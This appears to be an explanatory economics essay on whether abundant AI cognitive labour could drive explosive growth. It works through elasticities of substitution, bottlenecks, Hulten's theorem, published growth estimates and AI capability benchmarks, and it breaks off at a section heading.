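# Can cheap cognitive labour produce explosive growth? Bottlenecks and the diminishing value of intelligence in production

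## What the question asks and the economics it uses

Suppose a drug company has one laboratory and can hire any number of analysts for free. The first few read the literature, choose better experiments and clean up the data, so the company finds more useful compounds. The thousandth analyst has almost nothing to do, because the laboratory still runs the same number of experiments a week.

AI may put whole economies in roughly that position. It lowers the price of cognitive labour, meaning work that a person or an AI system can do by thinking and communicating alone. Reading an X-ray is cognitive labour, while setting the broken bone requires physical work. Economists and AI researchers disagree enormously about what would happen to economic growth if cognitive labour became nearly free.

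One camp expects scarce inputs to limit what cheap intelligence can add to production. These might include laboratories, electricity, skilled manual labour or the time a cell culture takes to grow. On this view, each extra unit of thinking adds less, and growth rises only slightly or temporarily. The other camp points out that an economy can multiply AI workers as it does machines, by investing output in chips to run them. The added workers produce more output to invest, so growth may keep accelerating until it becomes explosive. Economists call an input accumulable if people can increase it by investing output in it, as they can with chips and machines but not with human workers.

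The drug company example is consistent with both accounts, because nothing so far stops the company from building a second laboratory. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly the free analysts could get one built and what would then become scarce.

### The drug company in numbers

A production function is a rule that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Say that one team of analysts and one laboratory together produce 100 useful findings a year. What happens as the company adds teams and keeps its single laboratory depends on how well analysis can stand in for experiments:

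| Teams of analysts | Findings if σ = 0.5 | Findings if σ = 1 | Findings if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 133 | 141 | 146 |
| 10 | 182 | 316 | 433 |
| 100 | 198 | 1,000 | 3,025 |

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. When analysts become 1% cheaper relative to laboratory time, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of analysts to laboratory time by σ%. Two inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. In the right-hand column, analysts can presumably simulate many experiments instead of running them, but in the σ = 0.5 column they mostly can't.

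All the figures come from the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which keeps σ the same at every scale. With A teams and L laboratories, output is 100 × (½A^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ). At σ = 1 the formula becomes 100 × √(A × L). Keeping σ constant is convenient, but in a real laboratory analysis might replace experiments easily at first and hardly at all later.

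The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs held fixed. At σ = 0.5 the second team adds 33 findings and the eleventh adds 1.5. At σ = 2 the second adds 46, the eleventh adds about 33, and every later team adds at least 25. The marginal product of analysts falls in every column, but that fact settles very little, because the columns differ in whether output levels off. At σ = 0.5 output never passes 200, however many analysts are added. The laboratory is then a bottleneck (some economists say "weak link"), which is an input or task whose scarcity limits total output.

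Each input's cost share, the fraction of total production spending that goes to it, also shifts. If each input earns its marginal product, as it roughly does in a competitive market, analysts start with half the company's spending in every column. At 100 teams they receive 1% of it if σ is 0.5, still half if σ is 1, and 91% if σ is 2. An input's cost share is also roughly the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. With analysts at 1% of costs, hiring 10% more of them raises output by about 0.1%. Across a whole economy, spending can similarly drift towards the sectors where productivity grows slowly, which lowers overall growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol.

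### Growth rates and one-time gains

The company can also get more out of the inputs it already has. If the same team and laboratory produce 102 findings next year instead of 100, neither more labour nor more capital explains the extra two. Economists attribute them to total factor productivity, or TFP, which is the part of output growth that measured inputs don't explain. It includes the effects of new techniques and better management, as well as measurement error.

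A gain of this kind may be a level effect, which is a one-time rise in output, or a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in output's rate of growth. Suppose two identical economies each grow 2% a year. AI then raises the first economy's output by 20% in a single step, after which its growth returns to 2%, while the second moves to 3% growth. The first economy stays ahead for more than 18 years, then falls behind permanently. The two effects can be hard to tell apart while they are happening. If the 20% gain is spread over a decade, it adds nearly two percentage points to annual growth during that decade, and anyone looking at the statistics in year five could easily mistake it for a permanent change.

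Explosive growth means total output growing by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the modern world rate. Compounding turns differences in growth rates into much larger differences in income. An income of $50,000 that grows 2% a year reaches about $74,000 after 20 years. At 10% it reaches $336,000, and at 30% it reaches $9.5 million, doubling about every two years and eight months.

With σ at 0.5, unlimited analysts can at most double the drug company's output. If they arrived fast enough, the company could grow 30% a year for a little over two and a half years before growth stopped. A strict bottleneck therefore allows a brief burst of growth, but twenty years at that pace would require the bottleneck to ease.

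### Marginal returns to intelligence

The laboratory stands for many things in a real economy. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tried to list them in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrowed the economists' vocabulary and proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He gave the example of an air force that has run out of planes and gains little from more pilots, then guessed at what limits the returns to intelligence in the same way.

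His list starts with the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the result of the one before, so a project such as curing cancer may have a minimum duration that more thinking can't shorten. Missing data is another limit. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Some systems are also too complex to predict, especially chaotic ones, where small errors grow exponentially. If errors grow tenfold every week, making the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only three weeks.

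Amodei's remaining factors are human constraints and physical limits. Laws, habits and clinical trial requirements slow down technically feasible projects, and his examples are nuclear power and supersonic flight. Physics limits the speed of travel and sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.

He offers all this as a guess, and the items differ in a way that matters a lot for growth, since people can build a second particle accelerator with enough money and time but cannot raise the speed of light. Amodei expects other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve heavily at first, but he expects people and AI to find ways around many of them later, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. In the terms of the table, σ may be low over one year and a good deal higher over twenty.

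So he rejects both the idea of an overnight transformation and the idea that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He expects even AI that improves AI to have less effect than one might imagine, because the same diminishing returns apply. But he thinks major discoveries in biology, of which he counts perhaps one a year, could come ten times faster or more with many more talented researchers. Part of his evidence is that the same few people often make these discoveries, and that many could have come earlier. Biologists had known of the CRISPR sequences in bacterial DNA since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool. This suggests that insight was the scarce input, at least in this case. But the case was picked with hindsight, and it doesn't show how many equally promising ideas were abandoned before anyone could test them experimentally.

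### What AI can do in late 2026

The free analysts are partly hypothetical, but they become less so every few months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it, and defines a 50% time horizon as the length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. By then the leading models could finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, according to a news report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human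 Work* (Faisal, 2026). The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

A time horizon of a working week does not mean that AI can do any job for a week. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, so they are more like those of a new contractor than those of an employee who knows the code. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work. Some doublings of the horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

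The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as redesigning an engagement ring in 3D, animating an advertisement or drawing up a floor plan. The score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best score rose from 2.5% at the index's launch in October 2025 to 15.8% by mid-2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the newest scores, which are 41.3% for that model and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

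On these projects, task length is a poor guide to difficulty for models. In the Center for AI Safety's mid-2026 tests, success did not fall as the human working time rose. Models finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional does quickly. If an economy needs all of these tasks done, its degree of automation can't be inferred from the METR curve alone.

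### Cheaper, smarter and broader

"More intelligence" can mean several changes, and they have very different effects in the drug company. In each case, σ stays at 0.5 and the company starts with ten teams, one laboratory and 182 findings a year.

Cheaper intelligence lets the company run more teams of the same ability. With ten times as many teams, it produces 198 findings. Smarter intelligence lets each team do what no number of weaker teams could. If smarter analysts choose experiments so well that each laboratory run yields as much as two did before, the company effectively has a second laboratory, and its ten teams produce 333 findings. Broader intelligence takes on work that AI could not do before. If AI systems learn to build and run laboratories too, so that ten teams have ten laboratories, output reaches 1,000, and doubling both teams and laboratories from there doubles output. Estimates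 of how fast AI prices fall are directly relevant to the first of these changes but only loosely relevant to the other two.

Actual AI releases mix them together. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. The same budget therefore buys 25% more text, which on its own would move the drug company from 182 findings to 185. The Remote Labor Index score rose from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2. That gain looks far more important than the price cut, but we can't tell from a single score how much of it came from better work on familiar kinds of project and how much from success on new kinds.

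Economists usually represent broader AI with a task model, in which output needs many tasks and labour or capital, whichever is cheaper, does each one. The automated share is the fraction of tasks that machines do, AI included. This share can stay flat for a long time while models improve. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI systems on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group, by the standards it applies to its own staff. In October 2026 the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. Epoch had left making basic charts out of the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and it now partly automates that step. A model that meets 65% of the requirements may save a person some time, but the person still has to find and fix each mistake and so remains the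 bottleneck on that task.

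## Why output stays finite when one input becomes unlimited

With σ at 0.5, the drug company could not pass 200 findings a year however many analysts it hired. A whole economy can have a ceiling of the same kind, and the CES function shows where it comes from. Let C be the amount of cognitive labour, by people and AI systems together. Let P be everything else that production needs, such as machines, energy, materials and manual work. Output Y follows the same formula as the company's findings:

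Y = (½C^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and a large number raised to a negative power is close to zero. So as C grows, the term ½C^ρ approaches zero and output approaches a fixed multiple of P. At σ = 0.5, for example, ρ is −1 and the function simplifies to 2CP/(C + P). If P = 1, a million units of C produce an output of 1.999998, and output stays below 2 however large C becomes. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so C^ρ and output both grow without limit. Output also has no ceiling at σ = 1.

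The table below holds P at 1 and raises C a hundredfold. C and P start with equal cost shares.

| σ | C | Output | Marginal product of C | Cost share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.82 | 0.017 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.98 | 0.0002 | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.16 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 10.00 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
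| 2 | 10 | 4.33 | 0.33 | 76% |
| 2 | 100 | 30.25 | 0.275 | 91% |

Differentiating the function gives the marginal product, ½(Y/C)^(1/σ). Multiplying that by C/Y gives the cost share.

At σ = 0.5, the first tenfold increase in C brings 82% of the gain that unlimited cognitive labour could bring, and the next tenfold increase brings another 16%. By then, an extra unit of C adds about 1/2,500 as much output as it did at the start, while an extra unit of P adds almost four times as much as before (1.96 instead of 0.5). At σ = 2, the marginal product of C stays above 0.25 because the economy could produce output without any P.

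The ceiling is a multiple of P, so it rises whenever P does. Once cognitive labour is very abundant, output at σ = 0.5 is roughly 2P and grows at the same rate as P. Explosive growth would then require the combined input of machines, energy, manual work and the rest to grow by 30% a year, which the CES function does not rule out.

The height of the ceiling depends on σ. With equal starting shares, it is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times initial output, which is 1.35 at σ = 0.3, 2 at σ = 0.5, 8 at σ = 0.75 and 512 at σ = 0.9. A ceiling of 512 times initial output hardly matters for most practical purposes. At σ = 0.9, a hundredfold rise in C multiplies output by 7.5, which is fairly close to the factor of 10 at σ = 1. So we need to know how far σ is below 1, not just that it is below 1.

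### Infinite productivity in some tasks

The weights of ½ in the function are convenient for an example, but nobody can observe the right weights for a real economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, get around this by using cost shares, which national accounts do record. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some group of tasks while nothing else changed. If those tasks currently account for a share s of total costs, the answer takes four steps:

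1. Write output as Y^ρ = aC^ρ + bP^ρ, where C is now the output of the tasks that machines will take over, P is the output of all the other tasks, and a and b are the unknown weights.
2. In a competitive market, the cost share of the other tasks is 1 − s = b(P/Y)^ρ.
3. Let C become infinite. With σ below 1, its term vanishes, and the new level of output is b^(1/ρ) × P.
4. Divide by the old level of output, Y. The result is b^(1/ρ) × P/Y, which by step 2 equals (1 − s)^(1/ρ).

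Since 1/ρ = −σ/(1 − σ), new output divided by old output is

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The unknown weights cancel, so the result depends only on today's cost share, s, and σ. When s is small, the proportional gain is approximately s × σ/(1 − σ).

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2% of GDP, and to cognitive labour, which is about a third. They get the second figure from workers' share of GDP, about two thirds, by assuming that half of it pays for work that could be done remotely on a computer. The entries below are multiples of current output.

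| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 | no limit |
| Cognitive labour (s = 1/3) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | no limit |

Jones (2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*) told Stanford alumni that infinite software would make us "just 2% richer". This figure equates the gain with software's cost share, a shortcut that works at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.3, the value he and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than half as large.

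Many readers will find a 2% gain hard to believe, partly because s is defined narrowly. Its value roughly matches the size of the US publishing industry, which includes companies that sell software but mostly excludes programmers who work for banks and carmakers. Including them might double s to 4%, which would raise the gain at σ = 0.5 to about 4%. More importantly, s covers only what the software industry already does. If unlimited programming produced software that could drive trucks, driving would also become an automated task, and s would have to include the money now spent on drivers. The formula gives the value of doing today's software tasks without limit, but not the number of other tasks that better software would automate.

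For cognitive labour, the gains are larger and depend much more on σ. At σ = 0.3, output rises by 19% (Jones and Tonetti report 18% because of rounding), which equals about nine years of ordinary 2% growth. The gain equals about 20 years of growth at σ = 0.5 and about 61 years at σ = 0.75. At σ = 0.9, output would be 38 times its original level.

These gains are all one-time increases in the level of output. If the gain at σ = 0.75 arrived evenly over ten years, it would add about 13% a year during that decade. If it arrived over four years, annual growth would exceed 30% during that period. At σ = 0.3, the whole gain is smaller than a single year of explosive growth.

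### What happens to the displaced workers

The formula holds everything else fixed, which is a strange assumption to make about cognitive labour. In the calculation, people who earned a third of GDP leave their old jobs and never work again. If some of them became electricians, nurses or builders, the economy would have more of the inputs that had just become scarce.

Jones and Tonetti offer the calculation only as an introductory example, and their full model allows workers to move between tasks. As machines take over tasks, the same workforce is spread over fewer tasks, so each one gets more labour. Because the tasks are complements, this raises output.

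Suppose spending is initially split equally between cognitive tasks, manual tasks and tasks that machines already do. Cognitive and manual workers then together receive labour's two-thirds share of GDP. Let C, L and K be the three quantities, measured so that each equals 1 today. Then Y^ρ = ⅓C^ρ + ⅓L^ρ + ⅓K^ρ, where ρ = −2.33 if σ = 0.3.

1. Cognitive tasks become infinitely productive, so their term disappears. If L and K stay at 1, Y^ρ is 0.667 and output is 1.19, as before.
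2. The displaced workers move into manual tasks. They used to earn as much in total as the manual workers did, so if wages were equal there are just as many of them, and L doubles to 2.
3. L^ρ falls from 1 to 0.198, which means that manual work is less of a bottleneck.
4. Y^ρ is now ⅓ × (0.198 + 1) = 0.399, and output is 1.48.

Moving the workers raises the output gain from 19% to 48%. At σ = 0.5, it raises the gain from 50% to 100%. At σ = 0.75, output reaches 4.7 times its original level instead of 3.4 times.

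In the example, displaced workers at first have a strong incentive to move into manual work, because they earn nothing while manual workers' pay rises by 78%. But if they all move and the stock of machines stays the same, twice as many manual workers have to share it, and pay ends up 63% below where it started. The example probably exaggerates this fall, since firms would respond to such low wages by giving workers some of the tasks that machines now do. Still, it shows that wages can fall sharply even with a large rise in output.

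The return on machines rises to 3.7 times its original level, so investors would want to build more of them. If they keep building until the ratio of machines to output returns to its original level, output settles at 2.69 times its starting value, and average pay rises by the same factor. The technology and σ are the same as in the 19% calculation, but here workers can move and machines can accumulate, which accounts for the different result.

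I would not read 2.69 as a forecast, because every step uses round numbers and a single σ. Soon after a sudden change, 1.19 is the closer estimate, because an accountant can't become an electrician in a month and a country can't double its factories in a year. The larger figure applies once workers have retrained and investment has adjusted, which could take decades. Neither figure includes any help that abundant thinking might give to the remaining tasks, for instance by designing better machines for them.

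### Small gains and Hulten's theorem

Economists can often avoid choosing a value of σ. Under a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978, the effect of a small productivity improvement on the whole economy depends only on the size of the producer that improves:

percentage change in TFP = sales of the producer ÷ GDP × percentage change in its productivity.

If a producer with sales worth 4% of GDP becomes 1% more productive, TFP for the whole economy rises by 0.04%. For an input such as cognitive labour, the productivity gain is weighted by the input's cost share, as it was for the drug company's analysts.

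Surprisingly, σ plays no part here, and neither do supply chains or how easily workers change jobs. David Baqaee explains why in an essay for the EconomicDynamics Research Agenda (2021). In a competitive economy, what firms pay for an input measures how much that input adds to output. Resources are also already where they are most valuable, so moving a few of them barely changes total output. That leaves only the direct effect of the improvement, which is measured by the producer's sales.

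Both parts of the argument depend on competitive prices. If firms charge well above cost, their sales don't accurately measure what they add to output, and moving resources between firms can noticeably raise or lower output. Baqaee reports an estimate that removing such markups in the United States in 2015 would have raised total factor productivity by about 20%.

Even in a perfectly competitive economy, Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, because larger ones also change cost shares. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017) works out the effects of these larger changes. The next table compares Hulten's approximation with the exact CES output when cognitive labour's starting cost share is 50%.

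| Increase in C | Hulten's approximation | Exact output, σ = 0.5 | Exact output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.049 | 1.048 | 1.049 |
| Twofold | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| Tenfold | 3.16 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| Hundredfold | 10.00 | 1.98 | 30.25 |

For a 10% increase, σ hardly matters. For a hundredfold increase, the approximation gives five times the right answer if the inputs are complements and a third of it if they are substitutes. This is because it holds the share at its initial 50%, when the actual share falls to 1% with complements and rises to 91% with substitutes. Anyone who applies Hulten's theorem to a large change is in effect assuming that σ equals 1.

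Baqaee and Farhi add a correction for how fast the share changes. In logarithms, it is half the share's rate of change multiplied by the square of the productivity change. For a doubling of C at σ = 0.5, the correction works well, lowering the estimate from 1.41 to 1.33. For a hundredfold increase it gives 0.71, which would mean that abundant cognitive labour shrinks the economy. The correction is therefore not enough for the sort of change people expect from AI, and we need the whole production function.

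Baqaee and Farhi show why Hulten's theorem needs correcting by comparing Walmart with electricity generation, each with sales of about 4% of US GDP at the time. Because their sales are equal, the theorem predicts the same loss of output from a 50% fall in the productivity of either. But shoppers can go to other stores, so Walmart's sales would shrink relative to GDP if it became less productive. Factories can't easily replace electricity, so a shortage would push up its price enough to increase its share. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, Baqaee and Farhi find that allowing for oil's rising share increases the estimated loss from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

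AI would be a shock in the other direction, and complementarity would limit its effect on output. In the σ = 0.5 economy, cutting C to a tenth of its starting level reduces output to less than a fifth of its starting level, while raising C tenfold doesn't quite double output. We therefore shouldn't infer the benefits of abundant thinking from the harm done by a shortage. For example, a company that loses all its engineers may collapse, but that is poor evidence that it would flourish with a hundred times as many.

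How severe a bottleneck is depends on how easily workers can move between goods, as well as on σ. In one of the paper's worked examples, many goods go straight to consumers and labour is the only input. A good's share of sales, s, changes at a rate of s(1 − s)(1 − 1/σ) when workers can't switch between goods, and s(1 − s)(σ − 1) when they can switch freely. At σ = 0.3, free movement removes 70% of the correction to Hulten's theorem. The same effect raised the gain from 19% to 48% in the example with displaced workers.

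### Estimates of AI's effect over ten years

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses Hulten's theorem to produce the best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect. It multiplies the fraction of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving in those tasks. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) responds to an earlier version of that paper, keeping the formula but changing three of its four inputs.

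| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks where using AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labour costs in those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Addition to annual TFP growth | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Multiplying the four inputs in each column gives the ten-year gain. In Acemoglu's case, AI affects 4.6% of the economy (19.9% × 23%) and lowers costs there by about 15% (27% × 57%), so the total gain is 0.7%.

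The second estimate is almost ten times the first. Exposure accounts for a factor of 3, profitability for a factor of 2.2 and the labour saving for a factor of 1.5. The exposure figures differ because the 19.9% comes from a study of which tasks a language model could speed up considerably, while the 60% comes from a study of the abilities each job requires. The second study counts tasks, not their share of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume the two are similar.

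The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which found that AI would pay for itself in only that share of suitable tasks at the costs of the time. Using it in a ten-year forecast implies that AI gets no cheaper over that period. Aghion and Bunel instead assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which makes about half of the tasks profitable to automate by the end of the decade. If costs halved every year, the figure would be about 80%. I think they are clearly right on this input, although a single number from computer vision is a weak basis for either estimate.

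To estimate the labour saving, Acemoglu averages the results of an experiment on professional writing and a study of customer service agents. He leaves out an experiment in which programmers became 56% more productive, because he considers its task too narrow. Aghion and Bunel include it. They take the lowest and highest plausible values of each input and get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with Acemoglu's estimate at the bottom.

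The weakness of Hulten's theorem does little to undermine these estimates, because the changes are fairly small. With Aghion and Bunel's inputs, AI lowers costs by 23% in 30% of the economy. If the resources this saves can move freely to other tasks, a CES calculation gives a gain of 7.3% at σ = 0 and 8.1% at σ = 1, compared with 6.8% from the simple multiplication. Anyone who finds either estimate too low has more reason to dispute the inputs than the value of σ.

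The inputs look dated because the labour savings come from studies of people using the chat assistants and coding tools of about 2023, and AI models have improved a great deal since then. If AI eventually cut labour costs by 90% in all the exposed tasks, with exposure still at 60%, the same multiplication would give 31% over ten years, or about 2.7 points a year. This is only an illustration, since none of those studies measured a saving close to 90%. With a change of that size, the result would also depend on σ and on where the displaced workers go.

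Aghion and Bunel check their result against history, without using the task formula. If AI raised productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it would add 1.3 percentage points a year, and if it matched computers in the United States around 2000, it would add 0.8. They expect this boost to end once the whole economy has adopted AI.

Their calculations cover only AI's use in producing goods and services. They think AI could also help people generate new ideas, which would raise the growth rate permanently, but they say this effect is hard to quantify. In one of their examples, an AI system suggests new materials, potentially millions of them, but someone still has to test each one in a laboratory.

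## Measuring how well an abundant input replaces a scarce one

If cognitive labour became unlimited and nothing else changed, output would rise by 19% if the elasticity of substitution, σ, were 0.3, and 38-fold if it were 0.9. Nobody has measured σ between cognitive labour and the rest of production, because cognitive labour has never been cheap. Economists have measured it for other pairs of inputs, mostly machines and workers, and much of the disagreement about AI is about how well those estimates apply to cognitive labour.

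### Reading σ from what firms spend

Suppose two factories make the same chairs in different towns. Machines cost the same in both towns, but wages are $20 an hour in the first and $24 in the second. For every $100 of wages, the first factory spends $50 on machines and the second spends $45.60. If both keep their costs as low as possible and differ only in the wages they pay, these numbers are enough to work out σ from the equation

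ln(machine spending ÷ wage spending) = constant + (σ − 1) × ln(wage ÷ rental price of machines).

The rental price is the cost of using a machine for a year, including interest and wear.

1. The second town's wage is 1.2 times the first's, and ln(1.2) is 0.182.
2. The second factory's ratio of machine spending to wages is 0.912 times the first's, and ln(0.912) is −0.092.
3. Dividing −0.092 by 0.182 gives σ − 1 = −0.51, so σ is about 0.5.

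The second factory replaces some labour with machinery, using about 9% more machinery per hour worked. But each hour costs 20% more, so wages still take a larger share of its spending. At σ = 1 it would spend $50 on machines, like the first factory, and at σ = 2 it would spend $60. As with the drug company's analysts, an input that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of costs if σ is below 1 and a larger share if σ is above 1.

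This test can mislead if technology changes along with prices. If machines get cheaper and their cost share rises, σ may be above 1, or engineers may have found new uses for machines in the same years. The totals look the same in both cases. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that nobody can recover σ from the history of output, inputs and their marginal products alone. Economists therefore look for price differences unrelated to technology.

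### Estimates for machines and workers

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, apply the chair-factory method to US manufacturing, using a census of more than 180,000 plants. They compare plants in the same industry across local labour markets, after adjusting wages for workers' education and experience. Because high-wage areas might also have unusual technology, Oberfield and Raval repeat the analysis with wage differences that come from other causes, such as a pleasant climate, which lets employers pay less. Most of their estimates for individual plants are between 0.3 and 0.5.

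The figure for the whole sector is higher because customers respond too. When wages rise, plants that rely on machines gain a cost advantage and take business from plants that rely on workers. In simplified form,

sector σ = (1 − χ) × plant σ + χ × ε.

Here χ measures how much plants differ in their mix of machines and labour, and ε measures how strongly a plant's scale responds to its costs. In 1987, χ was about 0.1, ε about 2.9 and the plant-level σ about 0.43, which gives an elasticity of 0.68 for a typical industry. Allowing for shifts between industries, Oberfield and Raval estimate an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing.

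*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collects 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average is 0.9, close to the value of 1 that many economic models assume for convenience. But researchers tend to discard estimates near or below zero, which look wrong, while keeping equally inaccurate high ones. Correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5. The average falls further, to 0.3 (95% upper bound 0.6), when more weight goes to studies that compare industries rather than countries and to studies that account for the price of machines.

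The step from 0.9 to 0.5 has strong support, since several different corrections give similar answers. The step from 0.5 to 0.3 depends more on judgement, and Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about the best methods. Young's 2025 estimates, which Jones and Tonetti report, are 0.4 to 0.5 and come from a production function with machines, labour and purchased materials. Some well-known estimates are above 1, including Karabarbounis and Neiman's 1.25, which comes from comparing machine prices across countries, but the evidence as a whole clearly favours a value below 1.

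### From machines and workers to tasks

The ceilings on output depend on σ between tasks, which can be lower than σ between machines and workers. Suppose a car plant must weld and paint every car, and extra welding can't make up for missing paint, so σ between the two tasks is zero. If wages rise and the plant replaces some painters with robots, it will use more machines per worker. An economist who sees only the total numbers of machines and workers will then report a σ above zero, even though welding still can't replace painting.

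When wages rise, firms use less of the tasks that people do, and they hand some of those tasks to machines. Measured σ therefore combines both responses, but only the first depends on σ between tasks, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates for machines and workers as an upper limit on σ between tasks, for which they choose 0.3.

Their model assumes that a machine and a worker are perfect substitutes within any one task. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Software Eating the World?* that, in general, the totals show only the combined effect of substitution within tasks and between them. If replacing a worker with a machine within a task is harder than replacing one task with another, σ between tasks could be higher than the measured figure. That seems unlikely for tasks as different as welding and painting, but it is possible where firms can redesign the product.

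The right σ also depends on whether a calculation allows for tasks moving from people to machines. A model that tracks this shift needs the lower, task-level figure, because it counts the shift separately. A formula with a fixed list of automated tasks leaves the shift out, so using 0.3 in it would underestimate what AI could do over several decades.

### The income share of computers

Computers are the nearest precedent for an input that became abundant. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3.0%. They argue that this fall is what we should expect if σ is below 1, since businesses use far more computing than in 2000 but spend a smaller share of their income on it.

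Between the peak and the latest figure, computers' income relative to all other income fell by 31%. If the rental price of computing fell a hundredfold relative to other inputs over the same period, the chair-factory equation gives σ = 0.92. If the price fell only tenfold, it gives 0.84. If σ had been 0.3 and businesses had found no new uses for computers, a hundredfold price fall would have cut computers' share of income from 4.3% to about 0.2%.

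So either computing replaces other inputs fairly well, or σ is low and a steady supply of new uses kept computing's share of income from collapsing. The second account fits Jones and Tonetti's model, in which automation raises machines' share and better machines lower it. The late 1990s are also evidence of new uses, because computing's share rose even though computing was getting cheaper then too. We can't tell the two accounts apart from the income share alone, which is much better evidence that σ is below 1 than that it is close to 0.3.

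Other changes could explain part of the fall. The 4.3% peak came during the dot-com boom, when companies may have bought more equipment than they needed. Some spending may also have moved from hardware to software, whose share of income has risen sharply since 2017, according to Bontadini and colleagues. The move to cloud computing is a weaker explanation because it shifts income from the companies that use servers to the companies that own them, but mostly leaves the national total unchanged.

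### Prices and incomes of AI capital

Bontadini and colleagues propose tracking AI in the same way, through its rental price and its share of income. They measure the price by what developers charged for 21 models released between March 2023 and March 2026. The price per token fell at a trend rate of 24.5% a year. Adjusted for better performance, it fell 38.5% a year, with a 95% range of 14% to 56%. The adjustment divides the price by a model's score on a capability index. This is a rough method because the index has no natural zero, so a score twice as high doesn't mean that a model does twice as much useful work.

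If AI's rental price falls by 38.5% a year while wages stay the same, spending on AI relative to wages should fall by 22% a year at σ = 0.5 and rise by 28% a year at σ = 1.5. Spending on AI has risen sharply from a very low base, reaching an estimated $72 billion worldwide in 2025, excluding chips. But spending on a new technology grows at almost any σ while firms are still adopting it, so this rise doesn't show that σ is above 1.

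The evidence from software's income share is also mixed. Most of the rise in that share since 2017 took place within the industries that produce software, and it rose only modestly elsewhere. Official statistics miss some of the spread to other industries because they count a company's payments for cloud services as a running cost, not as income earned by capital. When Bontadini and colleagues add these payments back, the share outside the software industries rises noticeably, though the data can't separate AI from ordinary cloud storage and computing.

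They also estimate σ from 9 industries in 12 countries between 1998 and 2019, leaving out the software industry.

| Inputs compared | σ |
|---|---|
| All capital and labour | 0.54 |
| Computers, communications equipment and software, against all other inputs | 0.82 |
| Software alone, against all other inputs | 0.39 |

All three estimates of σ are below 1, but they predate modern AI, and the missing cloud payments probably make them too low. Bontadini and colleagues add that AI could change how firms combine tasks, as online retail did for shops, and that this might push σ above 1.

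### The pandemic as a natural experiment

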